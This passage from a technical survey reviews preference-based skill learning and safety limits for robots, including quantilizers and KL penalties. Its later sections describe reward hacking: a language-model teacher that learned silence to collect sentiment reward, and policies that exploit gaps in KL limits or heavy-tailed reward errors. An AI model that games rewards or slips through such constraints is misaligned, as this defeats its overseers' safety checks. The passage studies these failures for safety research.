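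Their argument for it is a short calculation. Suppose a share *p* of clips is irrelevant and the rest are split evenly among *M* wanted types. A label tells the robot something about a wanted type with probability 1 − *p*, however many types there are. For comparisons, they first pick one type and count a question as informative only if the first clip shows that type and the second doesn't. With *q* = (1 − *p*)/*M*, the probability of this is

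$$q(1-q)$$

If half the clips are irrelevant, a label is informative 50% of the time. A comparison is informative 19% of the time with two wanted types and 3% with sixteen.

Under this count, comparing a level cup transfer with a tilted one is uninformative because both clips show the same type of behaviour. Yet that comparison may be the most useful one for a household worried about careless transfers. People could express the same preference with labels by naming a category "carrying a cup level" and marking tilted transfers as irrelevant. But a spilled cup, a dropped knife and an arm waving in the air would then all be labelled "irrelevant", with no way to mark one as worse than another.

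The labels train a network to predict the category of a clip. Part of *z* specifies a wanted category, and the robot earns more reward when the network predicts that category from its behaviour. The method combines this reward with two others, for diversity and for exploring unfamiliar states, and gives it more weight as labels come in. To avoid wasting labels, the method sorts new clips by predicted category and shows people only those predicted to be relevant. With random sampling, 2% of clips from a hopping robot and 15% from a four-legged one showed relevant behaviour. This selection raised the share above 50% for all four robots tested.

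In a simulated room where the wanted skill types were journeys to different sectors, HaSD's coverage became clearly worse with four or more sectors, while semantic labelling covered up to sixteen fairly evenly. On the four walking and running robots, semantic labelling usually beat HaSD after further training on each task, but before that training its lead was not statistically clear. With as few as 40 labels, it did better than a method without human feedback.

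These experiments measured whether skills were relevant and how well they worked in later tasks. They did not count safety violations, so they do not show whether a named skill stays safe when a new reward ignores safety. *COLLIE* (2026) aims more explicitly at safety, using sparse human labels to guide skill discovery while avoiding hazardous exploration. The guidance requires no extra training.

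The study of semantic labels suggests that simulated humans may not label as real people do. Hussonnois and colleagues gave 400 labels themselves, in about 20 minutes, and disagreed with their simulated human on 30% of them. Random choices built into the simulation explain part of the gap. The simulated human also rejected journeys that ended just outside a target sector, which people often accepted. The finished skills looked much the same with either set of labels, so the method tolerated this level of disagreement in a simple room. In simulated tests with the walking and running robots, 10% wrong labels harmed the skills only slightly, but more than 50% clearly harmed them before further training.

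### Many users with one safety rule

HaSD and semantic labelling both learn from a single source of judgements, but a company that sells household robots would hear from thousands of people with different goals. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, assume that these people still share some safety rules. One user may want cups taken to the kitchen and another to the garden, but neither wants the robot to run into a child on the way. Lin and Brown try to carry these shared rules over to tasks that none of the users judged.

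They write the reward behind each user's answers as a sum,

$$r(s,a,g)=r_{\text{user}}(s,a,g)+r_{\text{share}}(s,a)$$

where *g* is the user's goal, which the method doesn't observe. The shared part is −*K* for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise. A new task comes with a reward *r*<sub>new</sub> that has no safety term, and the comparisons never state which part of a user's answer was about safety.

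The obvious approach is to train one reward model *r̂* on everybody's comparisons and mix it into the new reward:

$$r'=(1-\omega)\,r_{\text{new}}+\omega\,\hat r$$

Their first theorem supports this idea. If *m* is the largest user-specific reward in a single step, positive or negative, a user's goals can change the difference in score between two trajectories of *L* steps by at most 2*Lm*. If *K* is greater than 2*Lm*, even one unsafe action outweighs any difference due to goals. Every user then ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one, and so does a reward model trained on unlimited data.

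The second theorem concerns what else the reward model learns. With unlimited data, it ranks trajectories by a voting rule called the Borda count, in which each trajectory's score is the average share of the others that a randomly chosen user would place it above. Take a pair on which users disagree, with *N* other trajectories between them in the ranking of the largest group. If |*T*| is the total number of trajectories, that group's view of the pair is certain to prevail once its share of the labels exceeds

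$$\frac{|T|-1}{N+|T|}$$

When five of the ten ranked trajectories lie between the pair, the threshold is 9/15, or 0.6. It is 0.9 for two neighbours in the ranking.

Lin and Brown use the smallest *N* among all disputed pairs to determine when the group's ranking takes over completely. This minimum is always zero, because users who agreed on every pair of neighbours would agree on the whole ranking. With ten trajectories, the theorem therefore guarantees a complete takeover only when the group provides more than 90% of the labels. This is a worst-case threshold, and if there are just two groups with exactly opposite rankings, more than half of the labels is enough.

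The majority's goal can get mixed up with the safety rule. If most users want cups in the kitchen, the reward model penalises collisions but also rewards the robot for heading to the kitchen, even when the new task is to take cups to the garden. A small ω leaves the robot unsafe, while a large one steers it towards the wrong room. Lin and Brown saw both effects when one simulated group supplied ten times as many labels as each of the others.

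### Reusing behaviour instead of the reward

Their alternative is to learn skills from the comparisons and let the new task choose among them. Labels arrive in sets of 16 comparisons, and all the answers in a set come from the same unidentified user. An encoder summarises each set *S* as a vector *z* of four numbers, and a reward model that also receives *z* predicts the answers. Training maximises

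$$\mathbb E_{z\sim q(z\mid S)}\Big[\sum_{(\tau^1,\tau^2,y)\in S}\log P(y\mid\tau^1,\tau^2,z)\Big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid S)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where *y* records which clip the user preferred. This is the objective of a latent skill model, except that the network reconstructs people's answers instead of a robot's actions. Users who want similar things should end up with similar values of *z*.

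The next step is to train a low-level policy that acts according to *z*. Safe-VPL does this by reinforcement learning on recorded data, using the reward the model predicts for each *z*. Safe-CPL keeps the encoder but discards the reward model, and trains the policy directly to make actions in preferred clips more probable than those in rejected ones. In both versions, *z* stands for a way of behaving that some user would approve of, rather than a fixed sequence of movements.

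For a new task, Lin and Brown freeze the low-level policy and train a high-level policy to choose *z* at every step. The high-level policy is trained to maximize only the task reward, apart from a term that discourages values of *z* that are improbable under the bell curve. A hard limit also keeps each number in *z* within three standard deviations of the average. In their main experiments, the high-level policy learned from stored data without further practice, so they added a term that keeps its actions close to recorded ones.

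If each low-level policy is optimal for its own reward and a safe course of action exists, any mixture of them is safe, because an unsafe action is unsafe whichever skill produces it. Real policies are not optimal, but if each falls short by at most δ and the robot uses *m* of them in a row, Lin and Brown bound the expected number of violations by *m*δ/*K*, where *K* is the penalty for each violation. The bound can be loose because the robot may switch policies at every step. With 100 switches, a shortfall of 1 and a penalty of 10, it allows ten violations.

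The argument also fails for harm that builds up. Suppose the household accepts one small spill per trip. One skill spills a little near the worktop and another near the table, so each is acceptable on its own. A robot that switches from the first to the second halfway spills twice. Lin and Brown suggest running each skill for longer, which reduces this risk but makes the robot less adaptable.

### How much safety carried over

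Lin and Brown tested both versions on six simulated tasks with a shared safety rule. In one, a ball had to reach a target without entering hazardous areas that changed position every episode. The others required staying between two walls or below a speed limit. The table gives averages over the six tasks. A reward of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 1 to a comparison method with access to the true safety rule. A cost of 1 corresponds to training on the task reward alone.

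| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| True safety rule | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Labels about safety only, added as a reward | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Mixed labels, added as a reward (ω = 0.5) | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Safe-VPL | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The robots trained on the task reward alone scored highest because breaking a speed limit let them arrive sooner. Reusing skills removed 97–98% of the safety cost and kept most of the reward that a safe robot could earn. This is the best evidence so far that preferences built into skills can protect a robot whose new reward ignores safety.

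At ω = 0.5, adding the learned reward was nearly as safe as reusing skills, and its main weakness was poorer task performance. But ω is hard to choose. Averaged over ten values from 0.1 to 1, this approach had a cost of 0.35 with balanced labels and 0.45 when one group dominated. With the same change in labels, the skill methods' cost rose only from 0.02 to 0.03 for Safe-VPL and from 0.02 to 0.04 for Safe-CPL, and their reward fell by at most 0.02.

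Both skill methods did worse than their averages on the task with moving hazards, which most resembles a cluttered kitchen. Safe-VPL's cost there was 0.17 and Safe-CPL's was 0.07, compared with 0.10 for adding the learned reward. On the other five tasks, where the limits were fixed, neither skill method's cost exceeded 0.02.

The new tasks were also close to the old ones. Users in the moving-hazard task wanted the ball in one of four corners, and the new targets lay elsewhere in the same square. In another task, the simulated users wanted a speed of 0 or 5, and the new tasks used speeds from 0 to 5. For a two-legged running robot, the new tasks used the same two directions that users had already judged. The hazards were of the same kind throughout, so the experiments give little evidence of how a robot that has learned to keep cups level would handle knives.

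The simulated users also did not fully meet the condition in the first theorem. Lin and Brown set *K* to 10 because a larger penalty made it harder for the robots to explore. In the moving-hazard task, a clip lasts 16 steps and each step at the target earns 1, so the theorem would require *K* to exceed 32. With *K* at 10, a clip with one unsafe step and twelve steps at the target scores 2, while a safe clip that never reaches the target scores 0. A simulated user who follows the Bradley-Terry model would prefer the unsafe clip 88% of the time. The theorem therefore does not explain the low costs measured in the experiments.

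It also took a large number of labels. The main experiments used 80,000 comparisons per goal, in 5,000 sets of 16. Each of the six tasks had two or four goals, so each task took 160,000 or 320,000 comparisons. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, one person would need 67 to 111 hours to label a single goal. Lin and Brown found that using fewer sets mainly harmed safety and only mildly affected task performance. Using fewer comparisons per set, with the same total number of comparisons, also harmed safety. If a set contains mostly comparisons between two unsafe clips, the encoder may treat the less unsafe clip as something the user wants.

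In these experiments, every simulated user judged the same clips, which is unlikely in a real crowd. When each user judged different clips, Safe-CPL's average cost rose from 0.02 to 0.10, while Safe-VPL's rose only from 0.02 to 0.03. Safe-VPL had the advantage of a large collection of recordings beyond the judged clips. Some came from the practice of robots that Lin and Brown had trained with the true safety reward, so Safe-VPL had plenty of safe behaviour to learn from.

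Labels about safety alone gave a higher task reward and a slightly lower cost than either skill method, so this simpler approach may be better if a company can ask people about safety separately. Lin and Brown designed their method for answers that mix safety with personal goals, as ordinary customer feedback probably would.

### Divided crowds and shared blind spots

All the labels in these robot experiments came from programs. Lin and Brown acknowledge that real people may be less consistent, and that it is still unknown whether a shared safety rule would emerge from people's answers. When Lin and Brown randomly reversed some of the labels, safety costs rose while task performance barely changed.

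The Bradley-Terry model probably explains this. If 10% of answers are reversed, people appear to prefer a safe clip to a disastrous one only 90% of the time. The score gap that fits those answers is log 9, or about 2.2, however serious the accident was. Reversed labels also shrink the gap between a good delivery and a slow one, but the robot will still choose the good delivery as long as it scores higher. To avoid accidents, the gap between safe and disastrous clips must be so large that no gain on the task can make up for it.

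Real disagreement is harder to handle than random error. Suppose four members of a household insist that the robot keep cups level and the fifth doesn't mind tilting. A single reward model would mostly reflect the preference of the four. A skill library may keep a separate *z* for the fifth person, and a high-level policy that earns more reward for faster deliveries has an incentive to choose it. The term that discourages unusual values of *z* helps only if the fifth person's *z* is unusual enough.

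Lin and Brown reach a similar conclusion for users who agree on what is harmful but tolerate different amounts of it. The only limit these users all share is the most permissive person's. Lin and Brown also expect that a larger crowd is more likely to include people who break the safety consensus. A company could look for such people and exclude their labels, but it would then have to decide whose view of safety counts.

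Annotators can also all make the same mistake. Lin and Brown's method gets information about safety only from agreement among users, so the labels won't include any danger that every annotator overlooks. If people judge silent clips filmed from above, none of them will hear a cup crack or see liquid running under the cooker. Conversely, if all the annotators are impatient and prefer quick movements, speed becomes part of every skill in the same way as a real safety rule.

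More labels from the same people would only make such a mistake more consistent. When nobody can write down the true safety rule, Lin and Brown suggest checking the finished behaviour by collecting more human preferences. This check would be more informative if it involved people who had not supplied the original labels, such as a parent of a toddler or someone who uses a wheelchair, and let them watch the robot in the room where it will work.

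## What staying close to a prior does and does not guarantee

Most methods for reusing skills assume that a new policy will be acceptable if it stays close to an acceptable behaviour prior. SPiRL penalizes the high-level policy for departing from its prior, and SAFER keeps *z* within a fixed range. Lin and Brown found that a heavier penalty on improbable values of *z* made their robots safer but less capable. The protection a method gives depends on how it measures closeness and on whether the prior reflects what people want.

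### Limiting how often anything can happen

One of the simplest ways to stay close to a prior is Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, introduced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015). It ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected reward and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*.

Suppose operators break a cup on 1 in 1,000 trips to the table. A robot rewarded for speed, with *q* = 0.1, would pick at random from the fastest tenth of their trips. At worst, every breakage falls in that tenth, and the robot breaks a cup on 1 in 100 trips.

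The general proof is short. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Outside the best fraction, *Q*(*a*) is zero. Inside it, the quantilizer divides *D*(*a*) by *q* so that the probabilities add up to one, and an action on the boundary gets whatever remains. So *Q*(*a*) is never more than *D*(*a*)/*q*, and for any cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative,

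$$\mathbb E_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac{\mathbb E_D[c]}{q}$$

With *q* = 0.1 and an expected cost of 0.001 under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.01. This bound doesn't depend on the reward, so it holds even if the reward doesn't account for cups at all. The same guarantee doesn't hold for a policy that takes some action more than 1/*q* times as often as the operators do, because that action might be the only costly one.

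The costs must not be negative, though. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, extends Taylor's bound to rewards that overlook good side effects as well as bad ones. If operators sometimes wipe up a spill without being asked, their helpfulness can hide some breakages in the average, and the fastest trips may include the breakages but none of the wiping. If an action's unmeasured benefit is at most *b* and the operators' average unmeasured loss is at most *k*, the quantilizer's average unmeasured loss is at most

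$$\frac{k}{q}+\frac{1-q}{q}\,b$$

With *q* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.001, a benefit *b* of only 0.01 raises this limit from 0.01 to 0.1.

Carey also trained networks to imitate the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay up and move forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a robot that leaned over and fell. The quantilizers achieved the real aim better than reinforcement learning on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 was clearly better at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse on the other two tasks. Carey points out that a network trained on a sample of demonstrations only approximates the quantilizer in the proof, so the guarantee may not apply to it.

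The bound also has to apply to the whole trip. Suppose a cup breaks only if the robot hurries around three corners in a row, and operators independently hurry around each corner 10% of the time. Their breakage rate is again 0.001. A robot that quantilizes each corner separately with *q* = 0.1 hurries around all three every time and breaks every cup. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to tasks with many steps, under an assumption about the independence of costs.

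A controller that chooses one skill at a time could avoid the problem by instead drawing complete plans from the prior and choosing among them. If it draws ten plans and runs the best, harm is at most ten times as likely as under the prior, because the controller can run a harmful plan only if it drew one.

### How much harm a KL limit allows

A KL limit restricts the average of the log ratio between policy and prior, so it allows some outcomes to become far more common. If a harmful event has probability *p* under the prior, the smallest KL divergence that raises it to *p*′ is

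$$p'\log\frac{p'}{p}+(1-p')\log\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$$

A policy reaches this minimum by making all harmful trips more common by the same factor and leaving the other trips in their old proportions. For an increase from 0.001 to 0.1 per trip, the calculation is

$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.001}+0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.999}\approx0.461-0.094=0.367\text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. Someone who watched one trip by the new policy would get, on average, 0.37 nats of evidence that it wasn't the prior, equivalent to odds of about 1.4 to 1. The average is this low even though accidents have become a hundred times as common, because nine trips in ten still look normal.

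A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has a KL divergence of at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, so a KL limit of 2.3 nats is a fair comparison. The table gives the highest probability of harm that each rule allows.

| Harm under the prior | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | KL limit of 0.37 nats | KL limit of 2.3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 4% | 20% |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

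If the prior becomes a thousand times less likely to cause harm, the quantilizer's upper limit on the probability of harm also falls by a factor of a thousand. Under a KL limit, the same change hardly helps unless the prior gives the harm zero probability.

These are worst cases, and optimizing reward pushes a policy toward them only if harm earns extra reward. Under a KL penalty with weight α, the best policy for a single decision multiplies the prior's odds of harm by *e*<sup>*r*/α</sup>, where *r* is the extra reward that the harmful choice earns. Raising the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.1 means multiplying the odds by 111, so *r* must be about 4.7α, or 2.4 points of reward at α = 0.5.

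KL divergence also adds up over a task. As *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) sets out, the divergence over a whole attempt equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step, in the states that the new policy visits. A limit of 0.01 nats per decision therefore allows 1 nat over 100 decisions, which is enough to raise the probability of an accident from 0.1% to 22%.

### When the prior is a guess about people

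The calculations so far treat the prior as the operators' own behaviour, but in practice it is a network trained to imitate them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting KL divergence from such an imitator can fail even if the people it imitates would never act harmfully.

Staying close to a prior does not guarantee safety, partly because KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Imitation training makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small, and using the imitator as a prior limits KL(policy ‖ imitator). Neither limits KL(policy ‖ people), the quantity that matters for safety. Suppose operators would never carry a pan of hot oil over the dog, but the imitator gives this a probability of 0.001. This adds only −log 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, to the imitation loss. A new policy can then raise the probability to 0.1 while KL(policy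 ‖ imitator) is only 0.37 nats. KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite, because the operators would never do it.

The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the length of its program in bits. One hypothesis might be that the operators always carry cups carefully. Another might be that they do so until the first power cut, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. If there has never been a power cut, both hypotheses have predicted every recorded action equally well, so the recordings don't change their relative weights. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its weight is still 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times that of the first.

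When the power fails for the first time, the imitator therefore gives a reward-seeking policy at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> of its total weight. A robot that follows this policy departs from the imitator by at most

$$\log\frac{1}{2^{-\Delta}}=\Delta\log2\approx0.69\,\Delta\text{ nats}$$

If we take ten extra bits as a made-up example, this comes to 6.9 nats of divergence over the rest of the robot's life. Most of the divergence comes early, because after a few reward-seeking actions the imitator predicts more of them. In the theorem, Δ must be large enough to describe the reward, the unprecedented event and a number that depends on the target reward, plus a small constant. A tight enough limit on total divergence would still rule out the policy.

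Δ doesn't depend on how careful the people were. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem makes demanding assumptions, including an ideal imitator that no computer can run. The argument for danger also assumes that near-maximal reward is harmful, and Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier work to support this. The theorem proves that a high-reward policy exists within the limit, but not that training will find it.

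The theorem probably applies less directly to the simplest skill priors. The policy's penalty for departing from the prior falls after the switch only if the prior's predictions depend on what the robot has just done. SPiRL's prior receives only the current state, so a policy that behaved strangely would keep incurring the penalty at every decision. Models that receive the robot's recent history are closer to the theorem's setting. A prior without memory can still be wrong about unfamiliar states, as PARROT's was when it gave unsafe grasps a high likelihood.

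Cohen and colleagues don't recommend replacing KL divergence with a simpler measure such as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the policy and the prior give to any set of outcomes. If this distance were limited to 0.1, a policy could still move 10% of its probability to the action with the highest reward, even if people never take that action and the prior imitates them perfectly. A finite KL limit at least prevents the policy from taking actions to which the prior gives zero probability.

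### A teacher that stopped talking

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, a language model that was nearly state of the art at the time. Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a policy to write the teacher's. A separate network scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and that score, from 0 to 1, was the reward. Over each conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text), the policy's divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. The researchers built this limit into the policy because a fixed penalty either failed to restrain a high-scoring strategy or kept the policy from learning at all.

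When the limit on divergence from Mixtral was 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5, so mutual silence was reliably rewarded. The first few silences used up much of the 20 nats, but after them Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added little divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently.

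Ten nats is enough to make a 1-in-22,000 (*e*<sup>10</sup>) event practically certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the policy had moved further from real people than from the model of them. In pairwise comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5 preferred the original Mixtral's teacher to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 84.7%.

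The researchers also made the conversations longer without raising the total allowance, which lowered the average divergence per token. Silence stayed about as frequent with an allowance of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A developer who monitored only the divergence per token would have thought the policy had moved closer to the prior.

The evidence comes from seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because it earned much less reward. The resulting conversations were bad but not dangerous, and the experiment didn't test whether high-reward behaviour is usually simple, which the theorem needs. The experiment does show a policy finding an unusual pattern that its prior was slow to rule out, then following it with little divergence from the prior. Cohen and Hutter are much less worried about advanced systems that only imitate, as they explain in *Imitation Learning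 is Probably Existentially Safe*. The danger in the 2024 argument comes from training a policy to seek reward among the imitator's mistakes.

### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps every hypothesis that still has enough weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses gives it. Suppose three hypotheses about what operators do in a power cut put the chance of hurrying at 0, 1% and 30%, with walking slowly as the only alternative. The imitator gives 0 to hurrying and 70% to walking slowly, and in the remaining 30% of cases it asks a person what to do.

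If the true description of the operators is among the hypotheses it keeps, no action gets a higher probability than the operators themselves give it. It follows that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\text{cautious imitator})\;\ge\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\text{people})$$

so a limit on the left side also limits the right. The robot may ask often at first, but an earlier theorem by Cohen and others implies that the probability of asking falls to zero over time.

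This imitator is also impossible to compute exactly, and Cohen and colleagues have no practical version to test. They suggest that a group of separately trained networks might approximate the set of hypotheses. But they are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophic outcomes are possible without a strong argument that the group covers the relevant possibilities.

Even a perfect cautious imitator would only restore the limit on KL divergence from real operators. If they break a cup on 1 in 1,000 trips, a limit of 0.37 nats still allows the robot to break one on 1 in 10. The cautious imitator protects against things people would never do, but for things they do carelessly, a household would need a better prior, such as one built with preference weights, or a limit on the probability ratio like a quantilizer's.

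### How wrong the reward can be

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find that whether a KL penalty can make up for errors in a learned reward depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose the chance that the reward overrates an outcome by more than *x* points is 1/*x*². About one outcome in a million is then overrated by at least 1,000 points. Moving 1% of trips to such outcomes increases the KL divergence by about 0.08 nats and the average reward by at least 10 points. Moving them instead to outcomes overrated by at least a million points increases the divergence by about 0.22 nats and the average reward by at least 10,000 points. The false reward grows a thousandfold while the divergence less than triples, so no fixed penalty weight can prevent the exploitation.

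Kwa and colleagues call such errors heavy-tailed and show that some policies can then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. They also find that loosening the penalty can lead to arbitrarily high true utility when errors are light-tailed, meaning that their probability falls much faster as they get larger. For example, if the chance of an error above *x* were *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>, moving 1% of trips to the same one-in-a-million and one-in-a-trillion outcomes would add only about 0.14 and 0.28 points.

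The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, which is some reassurance for rewards learned from preferences, although they warn that future rewards may have heavier tails. This doesn't answer the argument about imitators, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues already rules out huge errors by restricting utility to between 0 and 1, and its policies still fit within the limit on distance from the prior.

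### Safe skills in an unsafe order

A robot can also cause harm by combining skills that are each acceptable on their own. Suppose it has learned to pick up a knife by the handle, and to take whatever it is holding to a child at the table. The second skill was safe in every recording because the robot was holding a cup. If a new task runs the two skills in sequence, the robot carries a knife towards the child. A KL penalty may not prevent this, since each skill can have a high probability given the prior's inputs.

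For a robot to run skills safely in any sequence, there must be a set of situations *G* that includes the one it starts in. Every skill it is allowed to run, when started anywhere in *G*, must do no harm while it runs and must end in *G*. Each skill then leaves the robot in a situation where the next is safe, however long the chain. The description of a situation has to include everything that affects harm, such as what is in the gripper, who is nearby and how much tea the robot has already spilled.

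The knife example violates this condition. If *G* includes situations in which the robot holds a knife, the carrying skill isn't safe throughout *G*. If it doesn't, picking up the knife takes the robot out of *G*. Approving each skill separately doesn't establish which skills may follow which, so the designer has to either make the carrying skill unavailable while the gripper holds a knife or retrain it to respond to what the robot is carrying.

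Small failure rates also add up. If each skill has at most a 0.5% chance of failing from any starting point in *G*, a chain of 20 has at most a 10% chance of failing. But the 0.5% has to hold in the positions where other skills leave the robot. A test that always starts with an empty gripper and a clear table doesn't measure that failure rate.

Slack and colleagues claim a guarantee for SAFER that would cover any sequence of skills. But the guarantee assumes that every state offers a safe action, so it does not cover cases where one skill leaves the robot in a state with no safe action. SAFER also infers the context from only the last 16 camera images, so the robot's description of the situation omits a child who left the picture before then.

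The range limits which values of *z* the robot can choose, but not how often it chooses them. The 15% ceiling on unsafe actions applies to a sample of recorded actions, so a high-level policy could still choose unsafe actions every time if its reward favoured them. SAFER's range is therefore weaker in one respect than a quantilizer, which limits how much more common any action can become. The grasping tests also don't show what happens when a robot combines separate jobs.

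Lin and Brown come closer to meeting the condition. Their safety argument assumes unlimited preference data and skills that are optimal for the learned reward. If the penalty for harm outweighs any possible gain, an optimal skill will avoid actions that are safe now but make a violation unavoidable later, so the next skill will have a safe way to continue.

The assumption of unlimited data is the weak point in the knife example. If users have judged clips of knives on worktops and of cups near children, but none of a knife near a child, the reward model has to extrapolate to that combination. A skill can be optimal for the resulting reward and still be dangerous. Lin and Brown's bound on violations accounts for skills that fall short of optimal, but not for errors in the learned reward.

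The experiments are still useful evidence on sequencing, because safety costs stayed low even though the robot could switch skills at every step. But the hazards depended only on the robot's position and speed, and no skill changed what a later skill would do, whereas picking up a knife does. A more demanding test would collect preferences about knives and about children separately, then give the robot a task that involves both.

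## Learning a reward for a new task from judgements about skills

A robot can perform a skill well but choose the wrong one for the task. For example, it might smoothly open the top drawer when asked to open the middle one. The high-level policy therefore needs a reward that reflects what people want from the task. In the second half of SkiP, Wang and colleagues learn that reward from a person's comparisons of what the robot has done.

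### Comparing sequences of skills

In each state *s*, SkiP's high-level policy picks a skill *z*, and the decoder runs it for *H* = 10 actions. The robot stores the starting state, the skill, the predicted reward and the state where the skill ended. From time to time, SkiP draws pairs of stored sequences, each five skills long, and asks a person which sequence in each pair is better. It then fits a reward model *R̂*(*s*, *z*) to the answers using the Bradley-Terry formula, with one score per skill.

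Next, SkiP rescores all the stored experience with the new reward model so that the policy doesn't keep learning from scores that later answers have corrected. Soft actor-critic then updates the policy, and the next comparisons come from the robot's new behaviour.

Rescoring was already part of *PEBBLE* (2021), a method by Lee, Smith and Abbeel that learns rewards for single actions. PEBBLE's robot first explores without feedback, as HaSD's does. A robot with a skill library needs this phase less, because even its first attempts consist of recognisable movements.

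Five skills of ten actions each make a clip of 50 actions, so each label covers *H* (here, ten) times as much behaviour as a comparison of five single actions. People could compare clips of 50 single actions instead, but the reward model would have to divide the credit for each label among 50 scores rather than five.

The drawback is that *R̂* gives one score to all ten actions of a skill. If the robot tilts a cup during the last two, the score can only discourage the whole skill. The robot can keep the first eight actions only if another *z* produces them without the tilt.

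### What the kitchen tests compared

SkiP needed 300 to 1,000 labels to solve most of its six kitchen tasks. At the answering speed Christiano and colleagues measured, providing these labels would take one person 15 to 83 minutes per task. Tripling the number of labels made little difference. Cleaning the recordings had taken only 120 labels, and Wang and colleagues suspect that recognising noise in a fixed dataset is easier than judging progress while the robot's behaviour keeps changing.

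A program, not a person, gave all of these labels. It measured how much closer each sequence had brought the kitchen to the finished task and chose the one with more progress. It used only the first and last states, so swinging the kettle past somebody's face along the way would not have affected the label.

Wang and colleagues compared SkiP with "Atomic Preferences", a method based on PEBBLE that imitated the clean expert recordings and then learned from preferences over single actions. Apart from the oracle, only SkiP solved most of the tasks, even though its recordings were half noise. But Atomic Preferences had no skills for either acting or judging, so the comparison doesn't show how much of SkiP's lead came from comparing skills. Giving both robots the same skills and changing only the reward model would measure that.

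They also tried a learned success signal, trained on a labeller's answers about whether a skill had just completed part of the task. With the same number of questions, preferences did better on five of the six tasks. Early in training, nearly every honest answer about success is "no", but comparing two failures can still show which came closer. The program could always identify the closer one because it calculated exact distances. Real people watching a robot arm hover above a worktop might often have to guess, which would reduce this advantage.

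### What a preference label means

SkiP's reward model uses the *partial-return model*, which assumes that people add up the reward within each clip and tend to choose the clip with the higher total. Lin and Brown also describe a *regret model*, in which people judge how close the robot's choices came to the best available. Its score for a clip is the sum of the clip's optimal advantages, *A*\*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) − *V*\*(*s*), where *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward that the best policy would collect from state *s*.

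If actions have predictable results and later rewards count fully, *Q*\* is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. The values in between cancel out, which leaves

$$\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})-V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a cup to a table and loses 1 point for every step. In one clip, the robot starts one step from the table, carries the cup away, comes back and delivers it. In the other, it starts six steps away and walks straight towards the table for three steps before the clip ends.

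| Clip | Reward in clip | Value at start | Value at end | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour, then delivery | 7 | 9 | 0 | −2 |
| Direct but unfinished | −3 | 4 | 7 | 0 |

Under the partial-return model, people choose the detour more than 99.9% of the time because it contains the delivery. Under the regret model, they choose the direct approach 88% of the time because the robot makes no mistakes in it.

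If people answer according to regret but a developer fits the partial-return model, the learned "reward" approximates the optimal advantage. Lin and Brown note that maximising it still leads to an equivalent optimal policy. So the mistake may do little harm for the task that people judged. SkiP may be an example, since its program compared progress and would have chosen the direct approach, yet the robot still learned most of the tasks.

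Reusing such a reward is riskier. An advantage learned for carrying cups to the table penalises every step away from the table, even if the next task is to take the cups to the sink. Adding a reward learned from a crowd to a new task's reward can cause the same kind of conflict.

Contrastive Preference Learning, the method behind Safe-CPL, builds on the regret model. It replaces the advantage in the Bradley-Terry formula with α log π(*a*|*s*), where α is a temperature. This removes the need for a reward model, but the method still assumes that people's preferences reflect regret.

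### When the reward model learns the wrong cue

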